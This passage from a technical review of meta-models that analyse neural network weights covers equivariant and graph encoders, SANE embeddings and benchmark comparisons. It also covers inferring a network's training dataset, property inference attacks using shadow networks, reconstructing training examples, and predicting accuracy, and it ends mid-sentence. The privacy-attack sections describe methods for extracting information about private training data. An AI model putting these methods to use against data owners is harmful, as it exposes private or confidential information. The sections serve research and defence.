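A more ambitious approach builds the symmetry into the meta-model's layers. According to Kozyra and Bronstein, Navon and colleagues designed such layers for fully connected networks in 2023, and Zhou and colleagues extended the idea to CNNs that same year.

For a single weight matrix, let $h_{st}$ be the number attached to the weight from neuron $s$ to neuron $t$. An equivariant layer can update it as follows:

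$$h'_{st} = \sigma\big(a_1 h_{st} + a_2 \bar h_{s\cdot} + a_3 \bar h_{\cdot t} + a_4 \bar h\big).$$

Here $\bar h_{s\cdot}$ is the average of the weights leaving neuron $s$, $\bar h_{\cdot t}$ is the average of the weights entering neuron $t$, and $\bar h$ is the average of the whole matrix. Reordering the neurons reorders the results in the same way, because averages do not depend on order. The layer has four learned numbers, $a_1, \dots, a_4$, whatever the size of the matrix. An unrestricted layer that turned 4,970 numbers into 4,970 others would need almost 25 million learned numbers. In practice, each weight is represented by a short vector instead of a single number, and each $a_k$ is a small matrix.

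A meta-model that applied this formula to each matrix separately would still confuse (2, −1, 3, 4) with (2, −1, 4, 3), because it could not match a column of one matrix with a row of the next. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues therefore add terms to the formula for the two neurons that each weight connects. Those neurons also belong to the neighbouring matrices, so the added terms link the matrices.

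The main drawback is that the symmetries have to be known in advance. They depend on the architecture, and designers of the early equivariant layers had to supply them separately for each type of network.

### Graph networks

A graph network gets the connections from the base network's own wiring. Each neuron becomes a node and each weight becomes an edge between two nodes, with biases stored at the nodes. The encoder then repeats an operation called message passing:

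$$m_t = \sum_{s \to t} \phi(h_s, e_{st}), \qquad h'_t = \psi(h_t, m_t), \qquad e'_{st} = \xi(h_s, h_t, e_{st}).$$

Here $h_s$ is a vector attached to neuron $s$, and $e_{st}$ is a vector attached to the weight from $s$ to $t$. The encoder computes a message with $\phi$ for every incoming edge, sums the messages at each node, and updates the node and edge vectors. The functions $\phi$, $\psi$ and $\xi$ are small learned neural networks that the encoder applies everywhere in the graph. Since a sum does not depend on order, the step is equivariant to reordering.

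The calculation is easy to follow by hand if the functions are simple. Suppose each message is the source node's value times the weight, and each node's new value is the sum of its messages. The input node stays at 1, the other nodes start at 0, and the edges don't change. In the network (2, −1, 3, 4), the first step gives the hidden neurons the values 2 and −1 and leaves the output at 0. The second step gives the output the value $3 \cdot 2 + 4 \cdot (-1) = 2$. For the network (2, −1, 4, 3), the same two steps give $4 \cdot 2 + 3 \cdot (-1) = 5$. The graph network can therefore distinguish two networks that have identical layer-wise statistics.

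Information moves only one layer per step, so an encoder needs many steps to relate the first and last layers of a deep network. Each step processes every weight. Training also requires storing the results of all the steps, so memory use grows with the number of weights times the number of steps.

Graph networks can also have too much symmetry. Swapping the output neurons for "cat" and "dog" changes what a classifier does, but a plain graph network can't distinguish the two versions. Designers prevent this by adding identifiers for each layer and each input and output neuron.

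An attention head's query and key coordinates must be reordered together to preserve the network's function. Its value coordinates can be reordered independently, and whole heads can be swapped. Kozyra and Bronstein found that an influential graph encoding by Kofinas and colleagues (2024) misrepresents these rules. It stores the query, key and value weights on a single edge without recording which head they belong to, so it allows some reorderings that change the function and rules out others that preserve it.

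### Embeddings learned by rebuilding weights

All of these encoders can learn directly from labelled networks. When labels are scarce, an autoencoder can learn from the weights alone. Its encoder compresses a network's weights into a shorter list of numbers, called an embedding, and its decoder is trained to rebuild the original weights from the embedding. After training, the designer discards the decoder and trains a small predictor on the embeddings of the networks that have labels. Schürholt and colleagues introduced embeddings of this kind in 2021.

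The training objective usually has two parts. One is the average squared difference between the original and rebuilt weights. The other, the contrastive loss, trains the encoder to give similar embeddings to two altered copies of the same network and different embeddings to different networks. The alterations include reordering neurons, adding noise and hiding some weights. The encoder learns to give a network roughly the same embedding when its neurons are reordered, but this isn't guaranteed for orders that didn't appear in training.

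Squared error also gives large weights more influence. If the weights in one layer are typically ten times as large as those in another, the same relative error counts a hundred times as much in the first layer. Earlier systems corrected for this layer by layer, which only works if all the networks have matching layers. Falk and colleagues instead rescale the error during training, using the mean and standard deviation of the weights being processed, so their autoencoder can learn from networks with different architectures.

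A close reconstruction of a network's weights may not preserve what the network does. When Falk and colleagues used their decoder to generate weights for 25 architectures, the resulting networks performed at or barely above chance on ImageNet until a few epochs of further training improved them. Drawing on earlier studies, they attribute this to small errors in the generated weights, which can ruin a large network's initial performance. Generating new weights is harder than reconstructing given ones, but an embedding can have the same problem. It may record most of the weights well but miss small differences that the network's function depends on.

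### Weights as tokens for a transformer

The first autoencoders of this type took in the whole flattened network at once, which is impractical for large networks. SANE (Sequential Autoencoder for Neural Embeddings) cuts the weights into short pieces of equal length, called tokens, and processes them with a transformer, much as a language model processes pieces of text. Each token comes with three numbers that give its position in the whole network, its layer, and its position within that layer.

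The original SANE slices each layer neuron by neuron and pads incomplete tokens with zeros. With a token length of 230, a first layer with 64 filters of 27 weights each takes up 64 tokens, one per filter, and 88% of their entries are zeros. Falk and colleagues flatten the whole layer before cutting it, so the same 1,728 weights fit into eight tokens with only 6% padding. However, a token can then start in the middle of one filter and end in the middle of another.

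They also replaced SANE's learned position vectors with fixed wave patterns. The version of SANE for ResNet-18 has about 865 million weights, roughly 70 times as many as the networks it reads, and 57 million of them only encode positions. Learned position vectors would have needed far more weights for the bigger models in the Hugging Face collection.

Cutting weights into tokens works for almost any architecture, and memory use is manageable because SANE processes a limited window of tokens at a time. But the method does not build in weight symmetries. Reordering a layer's neurons moves their weights to other positions without changing the network's function, and the transformer has to learn this from examples. It also has to learn which tokens hold a neuron's incoming weights and which hold its outgoing ones, and these may be in different windows.

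### How much the newer encoders gain over plain statistics

On small networks with a fixed architecture, encoders that respect reordering now perform about equally well. Kozyra and Bronstein compare their own encoder with published results for predicting the accuracy of CNNs trained on CIFAR-10. Kendall's $\tau$ ranges only from 0.922 to 0.941 across seven methods. ScaleGMN, a graph network that also respects rescaling, scores highest, but only 0.006 above the best ordinary graph network.

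Differences are larger on another standard test, where each base network stores one picture by mapping pixel coordinates to brightness, and the meta-model must classify the picture. For handwritten digits, early equivariant layers reached 79% to 86%, graph networks reached 95% to 97%, and Kozyra and Bronstein's encoder reaches 98.2%. For pictures of clothing, their encoder raises the best score from 80.8% to 85.3%. Here the encoder also runs each base network on 64 learned inputs, so it does not rely on the weights alone.

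Neither comparison includes layer-wise statistics, but one by Kalogeropoulos and colleagues does, on much larger networks. Their encoder, the hierarchical graph metanetwork, performs one step of message passing on the full graph of neurons and weights, then merges each layer into a single node using averages, maxima and standard deviations. Later steps run on the merged graph. For a ViT with 21 million weights, merging reduces the graph from about 47,000 nodes and 20 million edges to 88 nodes and 123 edges. Layer-wise statistics are the extreme case of this design, in which the encoder summarises every layer before any message passing.

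The table gives Kendall's $\tau$ for predicting accuracy. The last row shows the best result from up to four variants in each column, which makes the hierarchical encoder look slightly better than it is.

| Encoder | ResNet-18, all training data | ResNet-18, 10% of training data | Small ViTs (about 20,000 weights) | ViTs (about 21 million weights) | ViTs of unseen architectures (2 to 48 million weights) |
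|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise statistics | 0.837 | 0.677 | 0.879 | 0.877 | 0.795 |
| SANE tokens | 0.633 | 0.584 | – | – | – |
| Graph network on all weights | 0.900 | 0.744 | 0.916 | 0.804 | 0.577 |
| Hierarchical graph network | 0.902 | 0.860 | 0.919 | 0.940 | 0.863 |

With all the training data, the hierarchical encoder beats plain statistics by 0.04 to 0.07 in every column. On the ResNet-18 zoo, this means it puts about 5% of network pairs in the wrong order, compared with 8% for plain statistics. The advantage is greatest with little data. With 10% of the training checkpoints (about 560), the encoder leads by 0.18.

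The ordinary graph network does worse than statistics on both zoos of large ViTs. Limited memory is a likely reason for at least one of these results. On the ViTs with 21 million weights, memory allowed only one message-passing step, so information could travel just one layer.

On unseen ViT architectures, statistics rank the networks by accuracy fairly well, with a $\tau$ only modestly below the hierarchical encoder's. But they estimate each network's accuracy poorly, with an $R^2$ of 0.55 against the encoder's 0.96.

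Some of this success may again come from distinguishing early checkpoints from late ones, since each training run contributes five checkpoints. This ability helps every method in the table and does not explain the differences between them.

Plain statistics are more competitive when the target is the error on artificially corrupted images. On ResNet-18 they reach a $\tau$ of 0.864, against 0.870 for the best hierarchical variant, and they score highest with 10% of the data. On the large ViTs they score lower, at 0.899 against 0.938.

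The hierarchy clearly helps when the right answer depends on how layers combine. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues tested this with a bound on how strongly a network's output can react to its input, which is computed by multiplying and adding quantities from individual layers and blocks. An encoder with three levels (weights, layers and blocks) matched the ordinary graph network while using a fifth of the training data.

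SANE's low scores should be treated with some caution, because its training set was about a fifth of the size its designers used. *Nowcasting Future Performance for Population Pruning in Survival-of-the-Fittest Training* (Städeli, Meynent and colleagues, 2026) found a more even result when forecasting the accuracy of networks still in training, across nine zoos. Weight statistics worked best for forecasts five epochs ahead, and SANE embeddings for final accuracy.

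### One encoder for many architectures

Kozyra and Bronstein's encoder handles large and varied networks in another way. It groups all the coordinates that must be reordered in the same way into a set called an interface. In a simple network, a hidden layer is one interface, which covers the rows of one weight matrix and the columns of the next. In a network with skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, several layers must share the same order, so they form a single interface.

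A program derives the interfaces from the network's code by applying a rule to each operation. For example, addition requires its two inputs and its output to have the same order, and joining two lists end to end forbids any reordering across the join. Researchers therefore don't have to work out the symmetries of each new architecture by hand.

The encoder updates the features of individual weights with row and column averages, then summarises each interface and uses attention to compare every pair of summaries. A transformer with 85 million weights has 301 interfaces that can be reordered and about 84,000 neurons, so comparing all pairs of interfaces takes about 90,000 comparisons, instead of 7 billion for all pairs of neurons. Removing these long-range comparisons from the smaller version of the encoder lowered $\tau$ from 0.71 to 0.33 on the test described next.

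For that test, Kozyra and Bronstein trained 1,200 small ViTs with 100 different architectures and up to 9.1 million weights. They trained each architecture in 12 ways, combining four amounts of training data with three learning rates, and kept all 12 networks on the same side of the train-test split. The meta-model predicts each network's loss on 20 groups of image classes, for clean, blurred and noisy pictures. Its score is $\tau$, computed among the 12 networks of each unseen architecture and then averaged. On a subset small enough for every method to handle, their encoder scores 0.80 and the best graph network 0.55. On test architectures larger than any in the training set, the scores are 0.75 and 0.58. When both methods are trained and tested on the full range of sizes, the scores are closer, at 0.78 and 0.70.

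These figures come from one training run per method, and the first comparison uses only seven test architectures. Because of how the zoo varies, a meta-model could also get a high $\tau$ without reading each network in detail. Of the 66 pairs among 12 networks, 54 differ in the amount of training data. If more data always led to a lower loss, a meta-model that detected only the amount of data and guessed on the remaining pairs would score about $54/66 = 0.82$. It would still be using real information from the weights, but that information would be more about training than about the details of the function each network computes.

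The comparison also has no baseline that uses layer-wise statistics, only one that guesses a constant. Layer-wise statistics beat an ordinary graph network on both sets of large ViTs in the table above, so it is unclear how much of the 0.25 lead would remain against them.

Both studies also measured computing requirements on networks with random weights, which contain nothing for a meta-model to predict. Kalogeropoulos and colleagues show that one variant of their encoder can process a ViT with 86 million weights on a single 64-gigabyte GPU, where the ordinary graph network runs out of memory during training above 22 million weights. Kozyra and Bronstein test networks up to the size of GPT-2 Medium, a language model with 355 million weights.

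Time and memory are still obstacles at that size. One training step on GPT-2 Medium took 61 seconds and 64 gigabytes of memory. At that speed, 100 passes through a zoo of 1,000 such models would take one processor 71 days. Kozyra and Bronstein's program also does not support networks with rotary embeddings, a way of marking word positions that most current open language models use, so their encoder cannot yet process those models at any size.

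## Reading the training data from weights

The most modest claim to have read training data from weights is that a meta-model can pick the right dataset from a short list, for instance by recognising that a network was trained on MNIST digits rather than on one of four other image collections. A stronger claim is that it can estimate a property of unknown data, such as the share of men in a set of personal records. The strongest is that someone can recover individual examples, such as a particular photograph from the training set. Meta-models do well at picking from a list and have had partial success at estimating properties, but it is other methods that have recovered individual examples.

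### Picking the dataset from a list of five

Eilertsen and colleagues trained their main meta-classifiers on the 3,000 networks in their collection that share one architecture. Each network has 92,868 weights, with 16,880 in convolutional layers and the rest in fully connected ones. They discarded the networks that failed to learn, which left 1,758 for training and 880 for testing. They trained a separate meta-classifier for each of six training settings, including the choice of dataset.

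The most powerful version was a one-dimensional CNN that read the flattened weights. It had 15 convolutional layers, six fully connected layers and almost 11 million weights of its own. Because 1,758 examples are few for a model that size, the researchers used the last four snapshots of each network, which gave them 7,032 weight lists.

They compared it with a linear support vector machine, a classifier that separates categories with flat boundaries. Its input was 480 statistics, 16 for each of 30 groups of weights, such as the filters of the first layer or the biases of the second. Eight of the 16 described the weights themselves: the mean, the variance, the skewness (how lopsided the distribution is) and the 1st, 25th, 50th, 75th and 99th percentiles. The other eight were the same statistics for what the paper calls weight gradients. "Gradient" here appears to mean the change from one weight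 to the next along the list, rather than the usual direction in which training shifts the weights.

| Setting | Options | Accuracy from guessing | Where the linear classifier found the most information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | 5 | 20% | filters of the first convolutional layer |
| Optimiser | 3 | 33% | biases of the convolutional layers |
| Activation function | 4 | 25% | averages stored by batch normalisation in the fully connected layers |
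| Initialisation | 4 | 25% | no single place |
| Augmentation | 2 | 50% | – |
| Batch size | 4 | 25% | – |

The deep meta-classifier predicted every setting except batch size with what Eilertsen and colleagues call fairly high accuracy. To their surprise, the linear classifier was nearly as accurate, especially for the dataset, the optimiser and the activation function. It predicted the dataset less accurately when its statistics covered the whole network instead of each layer separately.

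The paper presents these accuracies as bar charts, without printed values. *Pre-training Meta-models for Interpretability*, a Cambridge master's thesis (Dordevic, 2023), cites a single figure of around 80% for both the dataset and augmentation. An accuracy of 80% would be four times the guessing rate for the dataset, but only 1.6 times the rate for augmentation.

### How the images could leave a mark on the filters

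A short calculation shows why the first layer is a natural place to look. A first-layer filter $w$ slides across an image and computes $z_p = w \cdot x_p + b$ for each patch $x_p$. If $\delta_p$ is the rate at which the error changes with $z_p$, the gradient for the filter is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w} = \sum_p \delta_p\, x_p.$$

With plain stochastic gradient descent, every update adds a weighted sum of image patches to a first-layer filter. Later layers receive the outputs of earlier layers instead of pixels, so their weights depend less directly on the images.

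Eilertsen and colleagues argue more specifically that the steepness of the strongest edge detectors in a network's first layer depends on the edges in the training images. Handwritten digits, for example, have harder outlines than most photographs. The most useful features for identifying the dataset were the 1st and 99th percentiles of the weight gradients in the first layer's filters, meaning the changes from one weight to the next. A row of filter weights such as (1, 1, 1, 1) averages neighbouring pixels, and its gradients are all zero. The row (−1, −1, 1, 1) responds to a vertical edge, and its weights jump by 2 in the middle. The extreme percentiles therefore measure how steep the strongest edge detectors are.

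The explanation is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. Large coefficients in the linear classifier show that it relied on these features, but not why the features differ between datasets. A more direct test would be to blur the images in one dataset, train new networks on them and see whether the meta-classifier's prediction changes.

The five datasets also differ in ways unrelated to edges. MNIST had 55,000 training images, while STL-10, a set of photographs, had only 5,000. With the same batch size, one pass through MNIST makes 11 times as many updates, which gives the weights more opportunity to change. Training also failed more often on STL-10 and CIFAR-10 than on MNIST, mostly with poor initialisation methods, so discarding the failed networks may have left the dataset correlated with the initialisation method. Eilertsen and colleagues balanced the number of networks per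 dataset, but this would not remove that correlation. A meta-classifier could gain some accuracy from the effects of either the number of updates or the initialisation method.

### What 5,000 consecutive weights reveal

Eilertsen and colleagues also trained local meta-classifiers, which take as input only 5,000 consecutive weights from a random place in the network, on average about 5% of the total. They trained these on 8,035 networks from the larger collection, in which the architecture varies, and tested them on 2,448. Linear classifiers did poorly because they no longer had separate statistics for each layer. Deep classifiers did very well compared with those that take a whole network as input, partly because their training set was larger.

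Classifiers trained on convolutional weights identified the dataset more accurately than those trained on fully connected weights. Fully connected layers alone were enough to partly predict the size of the convolutional filters, so a choice made in one part of a network also affects the weights elsewhere. Longer stretches of weights improved accuracy, and each doubling between 100 and 20,000 weights added about the same amount.

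The researchers then moved the 5,000-weight window through the networks at 20 stages of training and mapped the accuracy by position and training progress. The initialisation method became harder to identify as training went on, most quickly in the first convolutional layers and the last fully connected ones. This suggests that the layers nearest the images and the labels move away from their starting values soonest. Even those layers still showed clear signs of the initialisation method at the end of training.

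Accuracy for the optimiser was about the same throughout the network, except for a high peak near the first layers. Most of the linear classifier's information about the optimiser had also come from the biases of the convolutional layers. Batch normalisation may explain this. This step follows each layer, subtracting the average output and rescaling the result. The subtraction cancels any bias the layer has added, so the gradient for that bias is zero apart from rounding errors. Adam divides each gradient by a running estimate of its size, which can turn rounding errors into visible steps, while SGD with momentum leaves the bias close to zero. If this is what the meta-classifier detected, the trace identifies the optimiser but has no effect on what the network computes.

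The biases are unlikely to be the only informative weights. In a preliminary experiment, the researchers removed all biases and batch-normalisation parameters from the input of the local meta-classifiers and saw no significant loss of accuracy. These parameters make up a small part of most 5,000-weight stretches, so the result mainly shows that filters and weight matrices are also informative.

Overall, initialisation left the clearest local trace, followed by the activation function and the optimiser. All three were generally easier to identify than the dataset. Eilertsen and colleagues conclude that the optimisation method can affect weights more than the training data does.

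That ranking depends heavily on which datasets and initialisation methods were compared. One of the initialisation methods sets every weight to 0.1, and another draws weights with a standard deviation of 1. The other two follow a common rule (Glorot initialisation) that would give a standard deviation of about 0.1 in a layer with 128 inputs and 64 outputs. Differences that large are easy to detect. By contrast, CIFAR-10 and STL-10 both consist of small photographs of animals and vehicles. Five very different datasets and four similar initialisation methods might well have produced the opposite ranking.

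In language models, the spread of weights in each layer can also reflect the training data. Ye, Tian and colleagues (2025) report in *Analysis on distribution and clustering of weight* that the standard deviations of LoRA weights varied with the fine-tuning dataset, though they compared only two models and two datasets.

### Matching networks to images instead of names

A meta-classifier trained to name five datasets can only output one of those five names. *WeightCLIP* (Asefaw, Tzevelekakis and colleagues, 2026) replaces the names with images from the datasets. It follows CLIP, which gives a picture and its caption similar embeddings. The SANE autoencoder turns a network's weights into a series of embeddings, one per token, and a second encoder turns a small sample of training images into an embedding of the dataset.

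The two encoders train together with a contrastive loss. For a weight embedding $z$ and the dataset embeddings $e_1, \dots, e_B$ in a batch, where $e_i$ belongs to the dataset on which the network was trained, one half of the loss is

$$-\log \frac{\exp\!\big(\cos(z, e_i)/\tau\big)}{\sum_{j=1}^{B} \exp\!\big(\cos(z, e_j)/\tau\big)}.$$

Here $\cos$ measures how closely two embeddings point in the same direction, and the constant $\tau$ controls how strongly the loss penalises near misses. The loss is low when $z$ points towards its own dataset's embedding and away from the others. The other half of the loss does the same in reverse, from datasets to networks. The autoencoder must still rebuild the weights.

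Asefaw and colleagues trained 100 small CNNs on each of 20 image datasets and kept five checkpoints of each network, 10,000 in total. To test the embeddings, they predicted each network's dataset from its nearest neighbours. Accuracy was 77% for an autoencoder that had only learned to rebuild weights and 98% for one trained with the contrastive loss, compared with 5% for guessing. The 77% is arguably the more interesting result, because that autoencoder's embeddings grouped networks by training data even though it had received no information about datasets.

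There are reasons to be cautious about both scores. The five checkpoints come from consecutive epochs, 41 to 45, and are probably near-copies. The paper's main text does not say whether the nearest-neighbour test excluded matches between checkpoints of the same network. If it did not, a network's nearest neighbour could be the same network one epoch earlier.

The number of classes is another possible clue. The datasets have between 2 and 20 classes each, after a cap at 20, with eight distinct values. Knowing only this number and guessing among the datasets that share it would give the right answer $8/20 = 40\%$ of the time. A meta-model could learn the number from the final layer, either from the layer's size or from which outputs the training had used. But the final layer cannot be the whole explanation, because in a separate collection of ResNet-18 networks, simple linear classifiers identified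 the dataset about equally well from windows of weights throughout the network.

The datasets are also easy to tell apart. They include CT scans, Lego bricks, aerial photographs of cacti and characters from *The Simpsons*. The image encoder identified the right dataset 94.3% of the time from a single picture and 99.8% from 100 pictures. Distinguishing between two collections of similar photographs would be a much harder test for a meta-model.

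The shared embedding space also lets someone use images to search for a network trained on similar ones. With familiar datasets but new networks, the top result was correct 95% of the time, compared with 90% for TANS, an earlier retrieval method. Every figure in this comparison is a multiple of 5%, which is consistent with running one query for each of the 20 datasets. If so, the new method got one more query right than TANS.

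Six datasets were absent from training and so had no correct network to retrieve. For these, Asefaw and colleagues measured how useful the retrieved ResNet-18 was. Its accuracy on the new dataset averaged 26.3%, barely above the guessing rate of about 23.5%, as expected given that its outputs stood for other classes. After one epoch of fine-tuning it reached 55.6%, ahead of TANS at 43.2% but close to a simpler version of the method at 53.9%. The embeddings therefore capture some similarity between datasets beyond those used in training, but this falls well short of identifying an unfamiliar dataset from a network's weights.

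The method has so far been limited to image classifiers, with a separate system for each architecture. Asefaw and colleagues say it is unclear how to organise the embedding space if the architecture also varies.

### Finding out which class was missing

A meta-model that can name a network's training dataset may have learned little about the dataset's contents. For a more specific test, Dordevic trained 7,500 small CNNs on MNIST, leaving one of the ten digits out of each network's training images, and discarded 23 that performed badly. A transformer meta-model then had to identify the missing digit from each network's 2,043 weights. Guessing would give 10% accuracy.

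The meta-model correctly identified the missing digit 93.75% of the time when the nine remaining digits were always in numerical order. An output neuron's position is then a strong clue to its digit, and the meta-model only has to find where the digits shift by one. If the missing digit is 3, for example, the first three outputs stand for 0, 1 and 2 as usual, but the fourth stands for 4.

Dordevic then shuffled the output neurons so that their positions carried no information, and accuracy fell to 37.8%. This more meaningful figure is almost four times the guessing rate, so the weights contain some evidence of which digit was missing from the network's training data. However, the meta-model was wrong in most cases.

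She also tested whether the meta-model would benefit from first learning to fill in hidden pieces of weight lists, much as some language models learn by filling in missing words. On the shuffled task, this raised accuracy from 37.8% to 40.0%, but with about 1,000 test networks, chance could produce a difference of that size. The gain was clearer with only 500 labelled networks, where accuracy rose from 20.8% to 30.2%. On the ordered task, the same pretraining reduced accuracy from 93.75% to 84.5%. Dordevic suspects that it made the meta-model rely less on the pattern in the last layer, a pattern that helps only when the order of the outputs reveals the answer.

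These networks all used the same architecture, optimiser and activation function, so they were more alike than those of Eilertsen and colleagues. The result therefore does not show how easily a meta-model could find a missing class in a more varied collection.

### Estimating the share of a group

Computer-security researchers have studied a similar problem, which they call property inference. An attacker wants to learn a general fact about the training data, one the owner did not mean to share. *Lessons Learned* (2022) uses the example of a training set that is either 70% male and 30% female or evenly split. The attacker collects similar data, assembles many datasets of each kind and trains a "shadow" network on each one. These shadow networks are a small model zoo, and the attacker trains a meta-classifier on their weights and biases, then runs it on the target network.

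The target network need not have anything to do with sex. It might predict income, for instance. The composition of the data can still affect its weights, because the gradient on a mixed dataset is a mixture of the gradients for each group. If $p$ is the share of men, and $g_M$ and $g_F$ are the average gradients for men and women at the same weights, then

$$\nabla L_p = p\, g_M + (1-p)\, g_F, \qquad \nabla L_{0.7} - \nabla L_{0.5} = 0.2\,(g_M - g_F).$$

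The difference depends on how far apart the proportions are and how differently the two groups affect the weights. If men's and women's records have the same average effect on training, $g_M - g_F$ is zero and changing the proportions has no effect on the weights. If it isn't zero, the effect must still be distinguishable from the variation between random seeds. This is one reason to expect such properties to be harder to read from the weights than whether a network was trained on digits or photographs.

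Ganju and colleagues extended the attack of Ateniese and colleagues to fully connected networks and tested it on data that included census records, handwritten digits and photographs of celebrities. Because the order of neurons is arbitrary, they tried both sorting the neurons and treating each layer as an unordered set, according to *Privacy Inference Attacks and Defenses in Cloud-based Deep Neural Network* (2021). In the set-based version, a small learned function processes each neuron's row of weights, and the order of the rows doesn't affect the result. *Dissecting Distribution Inference* (2022) notes that later researchers extended this design to convolutional layers.

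The main obstacle is training the shadow networks. *Formalizing and Estimating Distribution Inference Risks* (2021) reports that Ganju and colleagues used 800 for each of the two candidate distributions, and the attacker needs enough suitable data to train them. Estimating an unknown proportion is also much harder than choosing between 70% and 50%. At 800 networks per proportion, covering 0% to 100% in steps of ten would take 8,800 networks.

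Opinions differ on whether the approach can work for large networks. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) repeats an earlier argument that meta-classifiers of this kind do poorly on deep networks because these are complex and have thousands of parameters. But a large number of parameters doesn't by itself make the approach fail, since meta-models have identified the training datasets of ResNet-18 networks, which have 11 million weights. Those datasets were very different from one another, however, and a change in proportions may leave a far weaker signal.

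A recent form of the attack uses networks' outputs instead of their weights. *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions* (2025) describes attacks on model parameters as easy for networks with a few layers but too demanding in computation and memory for complex ones. Its attacker queries shadow networks trained on data with different proportions of the property and gives their outputs to the meta-classifier. This avoids the computation needed to read the weights, but the attacker still has to train the shadow networks.

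The harm from a successful attack depends on what the data owner wants to protect. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* argues that the privacy risk is small, because the proportion of men in a dataset reveals nothing about any particular man. It makes an exception for federated learning, in which many participants train a model together without pooling their data, because a property of one participant's data may describe only one person or a handful of people. *Amplifying Machine Learning Attacks Through Strategic Compositions* identifies a different risk, which is that a dataset's composition can be a trade secret. The two positions are compatible. Ateniese and colleagues imagined a company studying a competitor's speech recogniser, which is a case about trade secrets.

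### Recovering individual examples

Recovering a training example requires far more information than identifying the training dataset. A choice among five equally likely datasets conveys about 2.3 bits, while an uncompressed colour image of 32 by 32 pixels takes up 24,576 bits. The methods that come closest to recovering examples work from the equations that describe training, without a meta-model or a model zoo.

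The simplest case is a single neuron whose weights start at zero. Each training step adds a multiple of the current example to the weights, so after training

$$w = \sum_i c_i\, x_i,$$

where $x_i$ is the $i$-th training example and $c_i$ is a number. If there was only one example, the weights are a scaled copy of it, and anyone can read it off. With 1,000 small colour images, the neuron's 3,072 weights are a blend of more than three million pixel values, and there is no way to separate them. Larger networks provide more to work with. A layer that connects 3,072 pixel values to 1,000 neurons has about three million weights, twice the number of pixel values in 500 images.

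Haim, Vardi and colleagues (2022), in *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks*, used a similar equation for networks with several layers. Theory predicts that certain networks, if training continues long after they classify every example correctly, approach weights of the form

$$\theta = \sum_i \lambda_i\, y_i\, \nabla_\theta \Phi(\theta; x_i),$$

up to an overall scale. Here $\Phi$ is the network's output, $y_i$ is the label (1 or −1), and $\lambda_i$ is positive only for the examples closest to the boundary between the classes. The attacker knows $\theta$ and searches for images and values of $\lambda_i$ that make the two sides match. From small classifiers trained on a few hundred images, Haim and colleagues recovered many recognisable training pictures. Examples far from the boundary do not appear in the equation, so the method has no way to recover them.

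Language models have far more training data, and *Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) aims only to find substitute documents that have a similar effect on the weights. The method assumes that the attacker has both a fine-tuned model and the reference model it came from. The difference between their weights is roughly the sum of all the fine-tuning updates, and the method searches a large collection of public text for documents whose gradients best match that difference. In a test on news classification, a model trained on the selected documents reached 80% accuracy, compared with 65% for randomly selected documents and 88% for the real training data. The method can succeed even if none of the selected documents was in the original training set.

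## Predicting accuracy from weights

Accuracy is easier to study than the contents of a training set, because a test run can measure it for every network in a zoo. Unterthiner and colleagues studied how well a meta-model can predict accuracy from the weights alone. Researchers have since tested new encoders on the same task.

### The founding experiment

Unterthiner and colleagues fitted three kinds of predictor to their Small CNN Zoo, which has one random seed per combination of settings. A logit-linear model multiplies each input by a learned coefficient, adds up the results and maps the total to a value between 0 and 1. Gradient-boosted trees add up the outputs of many small decision trees, each of which corrects the errors of those before it. The third is a fully connected neural network. The researchers tried 1,000 configurations for every combination of predictor, input and dataset,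 and kept the best.

The table gives $R^2$ for networks trained on greyscale CIFAR-10.

| Input | Numbers per network | Logit-linear model | Boosted trees | Neural network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistics of each layer | 56 | 0.727 | 0.984 | 0.980 |
| All weights plus training settings | 4,977 | 0.735 | 0.979 | 0.955 |
| All weights | 4,970 | 0.662 | 0.970 | 0.954 |
| Weights of the last layer | 170 | 0.707 | 0.969 | 0.968 |
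| Overall size (norm) of each layer's weights and biases | 8 | 0.542 | 0.960 | 0.950 |
| Statistics of the last layer | 14 | 0.605 | 0.941 | 0.933 |
| Training settings | 7 | 0.685 | 0.934 | 0.903 |
| Statistics of the whole network | 7 | 0.186 | 0.914 | 0.897 |
| Learning rate | 1 | 0.003 | 0.015 | 0.014 |

The squared errors in the paper imply that accuracy in this collection has a standard deviation of about 11.7 percentage points. For the boosted trees, an $R^2$ of 0.984 therefore means a typical error of about 1.5 points, compared with 2.0 from all the weights and 3.0 from the training settings. Layer-wise statistics also gave the best results on the other three datasets, with $R^2$ between 0.986 and 0.993.

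Training settings are a strong baseline for predicting a network's accuracy because they account for much of the variation between networks. A meta-model could therefore predict accuracy fairly well just by recognising the settings in the weights. Predictions from weights are still more accurate than predictions from settings alone. One likely reason is that two runs with the same settings but different random seeds can reach different accuracies, and only the weights reflect that difference.

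The paper reports no improvement from adding the settings to the weights, but its results show a small one on all four datasets. On CIFAR-10, $R^2$ rises from 0.970 to 0.979. The trees evidently do not extract all the relevant information from the 4,970 raw weights.

### Why a summary can beat the weights it comes from

The 56 statistics are easier to learn from than the weights, even though they are computed from the weights and so contain no additional information. Unterthiner and colleagues suggest two reasons.

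One reason is that percentiles require sorting, which the predictors probably cannot learn to do. A decision tree tests one input number at a time. If its input includes a layer's largest weight, it can check in one step whether that weight exceeds 0.5. If its input is the second layer's 2,304 filter weights, it may have to check them all, but the trees in this experiment could make at most 15 tests in a row. The other reason is that a predictor trained on 15,000 networks has far more opportunities to fit chance patterns with 4,970 inputs than with 56.

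Raw weights sometimes predict accuracy better than their summary statistics. For the last layer alone, the 170 raw weights score 0.969 and their 14 statistics score 0.941. This may be because the classes give the output neurons a fixed order. For example, the bias for "cat" is in the same place in every network, and a summary discards that information. The order of neurons in the hidden layers is arbitrary, so a summary loses less there.

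### What a failed network looks like

Unterthiner and colleagues also looked for a human-readable rule. Automatic methods for finding important inputs gave no consistent answer, so they inspected the CIFAR-10 networks by hand and noticed that accuracy often correlates with the range of the biases (the largest minus the smallest) in the first and last layers. Every bias in the zoo starts at zero, so the range measures how far training has moved the biases apart.

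In a plot of the networks by these two ranges, most of those trained with plain SGD lay along a line, and these performed worse overall. Networks trained with Adam or RMSProp, a related optimiser, formed two separate groups. One performed well and had wide ranges in both layers, while the other had accuracy close to chance. The largest bias in the last layer was below 0.1 in every network in the group near chance and above 0.1 in all those in the other group.

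The paper makes no claim about the cause, but a short calculation suggests one. For class $k$, the gradient of the usual classification loss with respect to the last-layer bias $b_k$ is

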